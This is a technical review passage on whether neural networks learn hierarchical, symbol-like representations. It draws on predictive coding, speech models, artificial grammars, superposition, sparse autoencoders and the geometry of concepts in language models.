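Later work also weakened the case that a network needs separate levels for this. In 1997, long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that can preserve information over many steps, succeeded more often and learned much faster than the chunking system in direct comparisons, without using a stack of predictors.

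### Edges from natural images

The 1999 model of the visual cortex also passed prediction errors upwards, but it predicted current activity rather than future activity. Given a still image, each level predicted the activity of the level below, which sent back the part the prediction missed. In a later review, Rao describes the general idea, called predictive coding, as transmitting only the unpredicted part of a signal.

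The network's first level had three groups of 32 units, with each group taking input from an overlapping patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A second level of 128 units covered all three patches. After training on thousands of patches from five natural photographs, the first-level units responded to edges and bars at various angles, and the second-level units responded to combinations of these. This is a simple hierarchy of parts and wholes, although the designers had decided in advance that the second level would cover a larger area and receive its input from the first.

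The model also explained why some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer. In natural images, a short line is usually part of a longer one, so the second level predicted long lines well and short ones badly. The units that carried the prediction error were therefore active for short lines and quiet for long ones. Of the 32 error units in the central group, 28 behaved this way, but only five did after the researchers cut the connections that carried predictions down from the second level. The higher level's activity therefore helped cause this behavior, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of any single feature.

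Training minimised a sum that, in its simplest version, was

E = |I − Ur|² / σ² + |r − r′|² / σ′² + g(r) + h(U).

Here I is the image, r is the first level's activity and U is that level's weights, so Ur is its reconstruction of the image. The second level's prediction of r is r′, and the constants σ² and σ′² set how much each error counts. The last two terms are penalties on the activities and the weights. The sum can be read as a description length, so training penalized complexity as well as error.

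With a penalty that favoured only a few strongly active units, the network formed small, localised edge detectors. With a plainer penalty, the researchers had to blur the borders of each patch to keep the detectors local. Earlier studies had also obtained edge detectors by favouring sparse activity, so these detectors can form without a predictive hierarchy. Rao's review applies predictive coding to responses from the retina to the higher visual areas, which strengthens the case for predictive coding as a theory of the brain but does not test whether the features combine like symbols.

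### One unit for sentiment

Elman's sentences were artificial, and the vision model had its levels built in. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) provided a cleaner case in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, usually one character in English, and it reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte.

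They then trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that favoured using few units. One unit carried almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on this unit's activation classified 92.30 per cent correctly, against 92.88 per cent for a probe that used all 4,096 units.

The researchers also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At its positive value, the network produced positive reviews. At its negative value, it produced mostly negative ones, though some of these still contained a positive sentence. The unit therefore affected the output in a way that matches its label. It also worked on film reviews after the network was trained on product reviews, which is some evidence of stability across surface forms and reuse in new contexts.

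It is much weaker on the third test. A single number can represent that a passage is favourable, but not that the reviewer liked the screen and hated the battery. The network would have to use additional units to link each opinion to its object.

Radford and colleagues had also chosen the training text because it resembled their test material. A reviewer's satisfaction affects word choice throughout a review, so representing it should help prediction more in this data than in most text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and the network did poorly at judging whether two image captions had related meanings. Later research on large language models has mostly looked for features in patterns across many units rather than in single units.

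### Phonemes, or something finer?

Speech is a closer match for Schmidhuber's sunrise than written text is, because it is a continuous signal, while text is already divided into letters. The obvious candidates for symbols in speech are phonemes, the smallest units of sound that distinguish words in a language, such as the *b* and *p* in *bat* and *pat*. Self-supervised speech models, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, learn from recordings without transcripts. Roughly speaking, they are trained to identify hidden stretches of the audio.

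Some of what these networks learn corresponds to phonemes. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) reports that when WavLM's activation vectors were grouped into 250 clusters, the clusters tended to specialise in particular phonemes. As with Elman's tree, the clustering method would have returned 250 clusters from any data, so the evidence is that the clusters match phonemes. English has only about 40 phonemes, so the clusters are finer-grained than phonemes.

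Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, looked for structure inside the codes. [d] and [t] differ in voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate), and so do [b] and [p]. If voicing has its own code, taking the vector for [d], subtracting [t] and adding [p] should give roughly [b]. They counted an analogy as a success if the result was closer to real examples of [b] than a random other sound was, but less close than another [b] was. All three networks had trained only on English.

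| Representation | Successes in English | Successes in 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Standard acoustic measurements (MFCC) | 19% | 19% |

The criterion is lenient, because [p] by itself is probably closer to [b] than a random sound is. Still, the acoustic measurements rarely met it. About two thirds of the analogies from other languages involved a sound absent from the English set, so WavLM's result is good evidence of reuse in new contexts.

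Choi and colleagues then added different amounts of the voicing vector to WavLM's activity and used a separately trained network to convert the result back into sound. Voicing changed gradually rather than switching from [p] to [b] at a threshold, and seven other properties also changed in the expected directions. Because the separate network produced the sound, the experiment shows what the vectors contain but leaves open whether WavLM uses those directions for its own predictions.

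Speech models also show some evidence of roles. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that the vector for one moment of speech encodes the previous, current and next sounds in separate sets of directions. This separation would let a network distinguish a [b] that has just ended from one that is about to begin.

However, a model can separate phonemes well without phoneme-sized units. Schatz, Feldman and colleagues, in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* (2021), cut recordings of English or Japanese into slices taken every 10 milliseconds and fitted a set of overlapping clusters to them. Their model was not a predictive network. The versions trained on Japanese were much worse than those trained on English at telling English *r* from *l*, which matches a well-known finding about infants. Yet the model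 had 10 to 20 times as many clusters as the language had phonemes, and each cluster stayed active for about a quarter of a phoneme's duration. When one speaker repeated a word ten times, the middle of the same sound typically activated two different clusters.

Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* that infants may likewise learn a space in which speech sounds are well separated, without yet dividing it into categories. WavLM's gradual encoding of voicing would fit such a space. A probe could identify phonemes accurately in a space like this, so its accuracy is weak evidence that a network has a code for each phoneme.

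A stricter test is whether a code stays the same when context changes the sound. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, tested this in Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words. After a syllable that ends high, a low tone starts higher than usual and resembles a falling one. Listeners compensate for this and hear an ambiguous syllable in that position as the low tone. Kirby and colleagues made about 192,000 test sounds by shifting syllables in steps between the two tones, and gave them to a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin. The similarity between the model's vectors showed no such compensation at any layer.

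Another version, with further training on transcribed speech, showed small shifts. Probes found some compensation in both versions, but the probes were trained on tone labels and did not match listeners on syllables played alone. The result is evidence against a stable tone code in wav2vec 2.0. It may not extend to other sounds, since an earlier study found sensitivity to context for *r* and *l* without training on transcripts. It also may not extend to other networks, since wav2vec 2.0 was the weakest of the three at Choi and colleagues' analogies.

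The most favourable recent result comes from Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*. They recorded children at home for up to 990 days and trained a separate network on the speech around each of eight children, in the order it occurred. One part of each network turned sound into discrete 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. Sequences that became reliably predictable went into a dictionary, which grew to thousands of words.

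Raviv and colleagues say in their summary that the units correspond to the phonemes of English, but they describe them more fully as becoming more closely aligned with phonetic structure while remaining "fine-grained and context-sensitive". The researchers also built the discrete units and the dictionary into the design, much like the levels of the history compressor. They gave the networks only clean synthetic speech, generated from transcripts of the original recordings. This removed the background noise and probably much of the natural variation that makes phonemes hard to learn.

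## Do networks recover a hierarchy that is known to be in their data?

Elman could check his network's tree of word classes because he had written the sentence generator. Ordinary text doesn't come with a record of its structure, and linguists disagree about the structure of many sentences, so when a network's activity doesn't match their analysis, either the network or the analysis may be wrong. Researchers have therefore built artificial languages with several levels of hidden symbols. They know which symbol produced each part of each string, so they can train a network on the strings alone and then compare its activity with the hidden symbols. They can also change one property of the language at a time, such as its depth or ambiguity.

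### Interchangeable strings

The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, is a method for making such languages. A symbol at the top turns into a short row of symbols one level down. Each of these turns into a row at the next level, and so on until only visible letters remain. Every symbol has *m* equally likely productions (rows it can turn into). The experimenters draw the productions at random, but no two symbols can share a row.

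Here is a small two-level language, with two productions for each symbol and two symbols in each production:

| Symbol | Can turn into |
|---|---|
| X | P Q or R P |
| Y | Q Q or P R |
| Z | R R or Q P |
| P | *ab* or *ca* |
| Q | *bb* or *ac* |
| R | *cb* or *ba* |

X can become P Q, for example, which can become *abbb*, *abac*, *cabb* or *caac*. The network sees only the letters.

Suppose the network has to predict the last letter. It is always *b* after *abc* or *cac*, which begin with a P, and always *a* after *bbc* or *acc*, which begin with a Q. The first two letters therefore help only by showing which hidden symbol produced them. A network that gives *ab* and *ca* the same code can predict the last letter just as well, and what it learns from strings with one pair will also apply to strings with the other. Such a code would pass the test of staying the same across surface forms.

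The training data doesn't label *ab* and *ca* as interchangeable, but the two pairs occur with the same answers in the same proportions. Cagnetta and colleagues showed how gradient descent can use this in a simplified two-layer network. At the first training step, the change in a unit's response to a pair depends only on how often that pair has occurred with each possible answer. Interchangeable pairs have the same counts apart from sampling noise, so the unit's responses to them change by the same amount. With too few examples, the noise hides this similarity.

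To test larger networks, they compared two averages:

S = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / ‖f(x) − f(y)‖².

Here f is the activity of one layer, x is a string, x′ is x with its rows swapped for interchangeable ones, and y is an unrelated string. When S is near 1, the swap changes the layer's activity as much as replacing x with y would, and when S is near 0, the swap barely changes it.

The networks were convolutional, so each unit took input from only a small patch of the layer below. They were trained to name the top symbol, one of *n* classes. When the training set reached about *n* × *m*^L examples, where L is the number of levels, S for the lowest-level swaps fell towards zero from the second layer upwards. Errors on new strings fell at the same training set size. Swaps at each higher level stopped mattering one layer further up, so the layers came to match the levels of the language.

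A hierarchy in the data was not enough by itself for networks to learn the task. Cagnetta and colleagues also made languages with the same kind of tree but no correlation between short rows of letters and the answer. Networks trained on these languages did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings.

### Each level needs more data

Those networks learned from labelled examples, whereas Schmidhuber's claim is about prediction. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a Theory of How the Structure of Language Is Acquired*, hid the last letter of each string and trained networks to predict it. Letters that share a parent correlate strongly, while letters whose nearest common ancestor is several levels up correlate weakly, and it takes more examples to detect a weak correlation. They calculated that level ℓ becomes learnable at roughly

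P_ℓ = *v* × *m*^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − *m*/*v*^(*s*−1))

examples, where *v* is the number of symbols at each level and *s* the number in each production.

In one of their settings, *v* is 32, *m* is 8 and *s* is 2, which gives thresholds of about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples for the first three levels. Each further level multiplies the threshold by *m*², or 64. Memorising whole strings would take far more examples. The three-level language has about 67 million strings, and a four-level one would have about 10¹⁵, compared with a fourth-level threshold of only 90 million examples.

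Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use a process called attention, which lets each position draw directly on the activity at other positions. Cagnetta and Wyart found this staircase in transformers, with the loss falling in steps near the predicted thresholds as the training set grew.

They looked for the codes themselves in convolutional networks. In some strings they replaced a hidden symbol with a different one, and in others they kept the symbol but chose another of its productions. Beyond the relevant threshold, the higher layers responded to a new symbol but hardly at all to a new production. This is good evidence that a network trained on prediction can form a code for a hidden symbol. However, the network's layers had the same shape as the language's tree, which made the tree easier to learn, and there is no proof that gradient descent must follow the route the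 theory describes. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) also lacks such a proof, since its theory rests on a proposed learning algorithm, though experiments with several architectures confirmed its prediction of how much data they need.

### Grammar categories inside a transformer

The random hierarchy model is a simple case of a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of its neighbors. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used harder grammars. Each rule produced two or three symbols, so the trees varied in shape, and strings could be up to 729 letters long. The most difficult grammars had only three symbols at each level, so the same few letters could belong to many different phrases, and a reader might need to see much more of the string to tell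 which.

They trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2 to predict the next letter, without giving it any information about the grammar. They then trained linear probes on its last layer to name the hidden symbol above each letter at each level. On the hardest grammar, the accuracies were:

| Level of the hidden symbol | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the letters) | 100% | 71.3% |
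| 5 | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 94.3% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 88.4% | 59.1% |
| 2 (just below the root) | 85.9% | 68.6% |

The right-hand column shows how well a probe can do without any learning by the network, a comparison Elman's work lacked. Training added nearly 50 points at level 4 but only 17 at level 2. Some of the weakness near the root came from how GPT-2 marks positions. A variant that instead marks the distance between letters reached 93.5 per cent at level 2.

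The codes were concentrated where phrases end. A probe limited to the activity at a phrase's last letter or the adjacent letters could identify the phrase's symbol. This makes sense for a network that reads from left to right, because the kind of phrase often can't be determined until the phrase is complete. After Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance, they still found extra attention from phrase ends to the nearest earlier phrase ends. They liken this to dynamic programming, a standard parsing method that stores results for short stretches and combines neighbouring results into longer ones.

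In another experiment, each bottom-level symbol stood for a bag of tokens, much as *noun* stands for many words. The network encoded each token's bag in that token's vector, so it represented a simple hierarchy of categories as well as the hierarchy of parts. But Allen-Zhu and Li did not edit any of these encodings, so the fourth test remains open.

### Broad distinctions and small parts

Networks tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) explain why in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a network that receives an item's name and predicts its properties. The network has two layers of weights, and its units output the weighted sums of their inputs unchanged, which let them solve the equations for its learning exactly.

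A small example dataset has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition splits a table of these items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. The pattern that all four items share has a strength of 2.65, and the one that separates animals from plants has a strength of 1.73. The patterns that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose each have a strength of 1. Broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and more properties.

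If *a* is the amount of a pattern that the network has learned, then under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where τ sets the pace of learning. The solution is

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the small amount present at the start.

The factor *a* on the right of the first equation comes from having two layers. While the weights for a pattern are tiny in both layers, changing either one barely reduces the error, so learning is slow at first and then speeds up. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. If *a*₀ is 0.001, the network is halfway to learning the shared pattern at 1.5τ, the difference between animals and plants at 2.2τ, and the difference between canary and salmon at 3.5τ. With a single layer of weights, the factor disappears and all the patterns develop at the same relative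 rate. The order in which the network learns the patterns therefore depends on its depth as well as on the data, and it arises without a penalty for complexity.

Real networks are not linear, and a hierarchy of parts seems to produce the opposite order. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) trained small transformers on a version of the random hierarchy model in which each symbol expands into two or three symbols. With three levels, this allows 1,872 tree shapes. The transformers again had to predict the last letter, and they were tested on strings with a shape that only about one in 10,000 training strings had.

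The loss fell through a series of plateaus that Parley could mostly calculate in advance. At the first plateau, the network used only the two letters before the missing one. It couldn't tell whether the last two or the last three letters formed a unit, and its loss was about 1.75 bits. Resolving this ambiguity lowers the loss to about 1 bit, a level the network reached when probes could first read the hidden symbol above the preceding three letters. Symbols higher in the tree became readable only at later plateaus. The deepest symbol appeared around the middle of the network, and later layers gradually improved the prediction.

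Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's network learns general categories before specific ones, while Parley's transformers learn small units before the larger units that contain them. The principle that a network learns the strongest statistical patterns first can explain both orders. The strongest pattern is a distinction supported by many shared properties in the case of categories, and a relation between neighbours in the case of parts and wholes. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) may connect this explanation to language models, since it applies the singular value decomposition to next-token training and reports that the components carry conceptual meaning.

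### When other mechanisms appear

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) ask in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* whether hierarchical data might also explain three things that researchers had already found in language models:

- induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current context and copy what followed it;
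- function vectors, the portable codes for tasks such as giving the opposite of a word;
- the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate when researchers disable an earlier one.

Researchers trained a transformer with 17 million parameters on artificial documents whose grammar ran from sections and paragraphs down to subjects, verbs and objects. They also trained an identical network on text in which each token depended only on a few tokens before it.

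By about 4,000 training steps, the first network had learned which tokens the grammar allowed next. Induction heads and function vectors appeared at about 6,000 steps. Rohweder and colleagues report that all three phenomena emerged at the stage when distances between the network's vectors began to match distances in the true parse tree. A probe eventually recovered about 90 per cent of the tree's links from the middle layers. The network trained on the other text developed none of these three phenomena.

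The timing is suggestive, but the second text lacked long-range dependencies as well as hierarchy, so an induction head that looked far back would have done little to improve prediction. Rohweder and colleagues' theoretical argument also starts from a hidden variable that influences distant parts of a text. They describe hierarchy as sufficient but not necessary for these mechanisms, and acknowledge earlier work in which induction heads formed on sequences without it.

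The Hydra effect also complicates the fourth test, which is whether the code affects the output. If several components carry the same information, disabling one may barely change the output even though the network uses the code.

### Shared codes can fade

Training may also remove a hierarchy after the network has learned it. Most long passages in a training text occur only once, each followed by a single next word. In this situation, the theory of neural collapse predicts that if a large enough network trains until its loss is almost zero, its final-layer codes for different answers will end up equally far apart, whatever the inputs have in common. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested how language models could still learn which contexts are alike.

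Their simplest language had two colours and four shapes. An input might contain an identification number, *dark red* and *small circle*, and the answer would be the single token *red circle*. Nothing in the answers indicates that a red circle is more like a red square than like a blue star. Yet after 30 passes through the 800 examples, the transformers' codes were arranged by shared colour and shape. In some networks, the correlation between the codes' similarities and those in an ideal arrangement of this kind was close to 1. By 10,000 passes the pattern had weakened, and the distances between codes were becoming more equal. Larger networks showed both the early pattern and its later loss more strongly.

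The result was similar for a language with subjects, verbs and objects. In a third language, the relevant word depended on the sentence's tree structure. The shared codes peaked later in this language and were still faintly visible at the end, especially in the narrowest networks, which had the least room to keep every answer separate.

Zhao and colleagues also analysed a much simpler model. They proved that, under certain assumptions, its first training step pushes the codes towards shared features, while the lowest possible loss requires equal distances between codes. The shared codes in this model were therefore a stage on the way to the minimum, which is evidence against the idea that lower prediction loss always brings better reusable codes.

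This collapse may matter less for large language models. The small transformers were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text about once. Short contexts also recur with different next words, so training continues to favor similar representations for similar contexts. Even in the small transformers, the collapse was generally strongest near the output, and earlier layers could retain the shared structure.

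### The shortest grammar

A network can fit its training data with a hierarchical rule or with a simpler-looking one that gives the same answers on that data. For example, an English speaker turns "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving *does* to the front. A hierarchical rule (move the main verb's auxiliary) and a linear rule (move the first auxiliary) both give this result. They disagree on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

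Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on examples that fit both rules and tested them on sentences that separate the two. They compared five training objectives on five tasks, including English and German questions, passives and verb agreement:

- language modelling, which predicts every token of both the original sentence and the answer;
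- sequence-to-sequence training, which predicts only the answer and uses a separate network to read the original;
- prefix language modelling, which also predicts only the answer, but with a single network;
- classification, for example choosing which auxiliary comes first;
- filling in selected gaps.

Nearly all the networks mastered sentences like those in training. Only language modelling led to strong hierarchical generalisation on all five tasks, though not in every run. On English questions, networks trained this way averaged about 75 per cent, with some runs at 100. Prefix language modelling did as well on some tasks in some configurations, so predicting the original sentence helps but is not always necessary. A recurrent network also generalised hierarchically on English questions when trained on language modelling, but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective.

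A network's overall behaviour can hide a mixture of rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that followed the hierarchical rule on only 30 per cent of the separating sentences. When they switched off some of its attention heads (the parallel units of the attention mechanism), the remaining network followed that rule every time. When they switched off a different selection, it always followed the linear rule. They could find both subnetworks for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule. After they added training examples that ruled out the linear rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

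They explain the preference by arguing that a hierarchical grammar describes whole sentences more simply, even if the linear rule looks simpler for one auxiliary. In a grammar that generates words strictly from left to right, each rule must also keep track of what comes next, so the rules for a noun phrase must be repeated for each place one can occur. A hierarchical grammar can state them once and reuse them.

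Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea on verb agreement by writing grammars of both kinds and comparing their posterior probabilities. Bayes' rule makes the posterior of a grammar G, given data D, proportional to P(G) × P(D | G), where the prior P(G) is higher for simpler grammars. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log₂ P(G) − log₂ P(D | G).

This sum is the two-part description length, so the grammar with the highest posterior is the one with the shortest total description.

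Transformers generalised hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior, but not on a dataset where a left-to-right grammar did. This links the rule a network learns to compression more directly than probes can. However, the link is a correlation across a few datasets, and some other difference between the datasets might explain it. The comparison also covers only hand-written grammars, which may not be the shortest descriptions available to a transformer.

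### What changes with natural language

In some ways, natural language is easier to learn than these artificial languages. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a transformer with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from a standard collection of parsed English sentences. The grammar's sentences averaged only 28 tokens, and neighbouring words usually revealed what kind of phrase they belonged to.

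English contains much more than such a grammar captures. "I saw him with the binoculars" has two valid parse trees, and a reader needs to know the situation to choose between them. Context-free rules can't describe some constructions in human languages. Words and rules also vary greatly in frequency, whereas the random hierarchy model makes every production equally likely, which is partly why its steps are so neat. A smooth loss curve from ordinary text could be made up of many small steps of this kind, or it might contain none.

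Natural text also has several hierarchies at once. *Dog* belongs to the category of animals, to a noun phrase and to a paragraph about pets, and a network's code for the word may reflect all three. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their third language only one part of speech and marking its tree with brackets. They note that if the network had to learn both grammar and meaning, there would be no single correct pattern of similarities to test against.

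Some predictions can be tested on data whose hierarchy isn't known. Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, one character at a time. When they limited how far back a network could look, its loss stopped improving once the training set reached a certain size. That size grew roughly as the 2.8th power of the distance, so doubling the distance increased it about sevenfold. This growth was in line with how quickly correlations between characters weakened. The result supports their account of why long-range structure takes longer to learn, but it does not test for hidden symbols, because the prediction uses only correlations between characters.

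Correlations between words may even be enough to produce a hierarchy of categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy in language models to these correlations. The words "dog" and "cat" appear in similar contexts, and both share some contexts with the names of other animals, so a network that reflects those statistics would place them near each other within a larger group of animals.

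## What hierarchical features have been found in large language models?

Researchers knew which hidden symbols to look for in the artificial languages of the last section, but they don't in a large language model. Examining individual neurons is often the wrong way to find them, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 was unusually easy to interpret.

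### More features than neurons

The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is a direction (or other pattern) in activation space that responds to one identifiable regularity. If the directions are allowed to overlap, a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a tiny network that squeezes a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

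h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose three features share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart and b set to zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the network computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, and ReLU turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the result after ReLU is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both are recovered at half their true strength. Overlap therefore causes errors only when features are active together. These errors are rare because most things a text can mention are absent from most sentences. But neither neuron stands for one feature, because the activity of each depends on several.

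*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as a lossy code. This report calls it activation compression, since two numbers can't record every combination of three features. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a network can keep all its features at right angles if it represents no more features than it has dimensions. Beyond that point, features must overlap, and the network may leave some out. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features tended to be better represented, much as only frequent strings were given a symbol in the earlier dictionary example.

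These are all small models. Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to also have both single-purpose and multi-purpose neurons, but were much less certain that the exact geometry would be the same.

### A dictionary for activations

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activation vectors, each from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The language model itself stays frozen. For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes

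a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Σ a_f d_f + b_dec.

Here a_f is the activity of feature f, d_f is its direction, and σ sets low values to zero. If every direction has length 1, a typical training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a_f.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* most active features. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 features, of which only hundreds are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most or, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, by adding its direction to the activations and seeing what changes.

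The loss is a little like a description length, with one penalty for the code and another for its errors. But the penalty for the code depends on how active the features are, not on the number of bits, and the loss doesn't penalize a bigger dictionary.

An autoencoder's penalty on activity can hide a hierarchy. Suppose a network represents *dog* as (4, 3) and *cat* as (4, −3), where the first number marks an animal and the second indicates which kind. An autoencoder could rebuild *dog* exactly as 4 times an animal direction, (1, 0), plus 3 times a second direction, (0, 1), for a total activity of 7. It could also rebuild *dog* exactly as 5 times a single *dog* direction, (0.8, 0.6), for an activity of 5. With no error, the loss is λ times the activity, so if λ is 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.5. Training therefore favours the single *dog* feature, even though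 the network built its vector from an animal part and a dog part.

### When features split

The same example shows why features split as dictionaries grow. An autoencoder with only one feature does best with the animal direction, which responds to both words but leaves a squared error of about 9 on each. An autoencoder with two features can eliminate the error by using a *dog* direction, (0.8, 0.6), and a *cat* direction, (0.8, −0.6). It then has no animal feature, and the category remains only as the component of 0.8 that both directions have along the original animal direction.

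A tree of concepts made by lining up dictionaries of increasing size can't be taken at face value, because a bigger dictionary, like Elman's clustering, makes finer divisions in any data. Directions shared between features are better evidence. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that features that tend to be active together also lie close together, far more than they would if the geometry were random. For instance, features for mathematics and computer code formed their own "lobe". This finding supports broad groupings, but not a detailed tree.

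More recent work casts doubt on how reliably splitting reflects the network's own structure. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted dictionaries to several stages of training at once and saw splitting only rarely, among very active features. The split features had similar meanings and directions but slightly different patterns of activity. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. Dictionaries can also show feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over cases that a broader one should cover. So a missing *animal* feature may be due more to the dictionary than to the network.

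### Right angles between categories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, started from a prediction about geometry instead of a dictionary. A language model's last layer has one vector for each token in its vocabulary. If λ is the model's final activation and g(y) the vector for token y, then

log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = λ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

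Adding a vector v to λ changes this by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). A pure *animal* vector should make *dog* more likely relative to *oak* without changing how likely *dog* is relative to *parrot*. This requires g(y) to have the same dot product with v for every animal word y. The vector for *mammal* should therefore be the vector for *animal* plus a vector at right angles to it, like the (4, 0) and (0, 3) that made up *dog* above.

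They tested this on Google's Gemma 2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They rescaled the token vectors to vary equally in every direction, then estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The held-out words scored close to 1 on their category's vector, as the theory predicts, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0.

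The predicted separation between levels held on average. Adding the vector that leads from *plant* to *animal* raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for many individual pairs rose or fell by a factor of about three. The intervention is also limited because its effect follows from the dot products in the last layer, whatever the context, and doesn't show how earlier layers use the category.

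*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argued that the right angles are a trivial consequence of the method. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 numbers each, and two random directions in a space that large are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Rescaling pushes vectors further apart. The paper reported the same geometry for categories of random objects, and even for the token vectors of an untrained model.

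Park conceded that the original experiments had too few baselines, and added some. With a randomly chosen parent category, the cosine was no longer near zero, so high dimension alone didn't explain the result. But shuffled vectors still produced right angles, because every word in the *mammal* list was also in the *animal* list. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each category. After that, only the real vectors produced right angles. I think this settles the narrow point that the geometry reflects something about meaning, although a plot of right angles without that last control is very weak evidence for it.

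The reason for this geometry is still in doubt. Nava and Wyart obtained it in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* without assuming that the model needs clean category controls. They measured how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. For a small family of organism words, a curve fitted to this measure falls by about 70 per cent with each step between words in the WordNet tree. The value is about 0.57 for *tree* and *plant*, which are one step apart, and about 0.01 for *tree* and *bird*, which are four steps apart.

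They proved that, for any positive measure that falls with distance in this way, the strongest patterns that distinguish branches of a regular tree separate broad branches first and finer ones later. This broad-to-fine order appeared in both Gemma and word2vec, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles. The hierarchy is therefore real, but its presence in the last layer isn't evidence of a mechanism for handling categories.

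### Parents in the middle layers

The final layer is an odd place to look for concepts because it is used to choose the next token. It also has no single vector for a name that takes several tokens, such as *Babe Ruth*. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked at intermediate layers in four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.

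Researchers gave a model prompts such as "Tokyo is part of" and used a single linear map to approximate how the model gets from its vector for Tokyo in an earlier layer to its vector for Japan in a later one. Running the map backwards gave a direction for each parent concept, such as Japan. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. For people, organisations, organisms and research topics, they also fitted the maps on some branches of the hierarchy and tested them on others.

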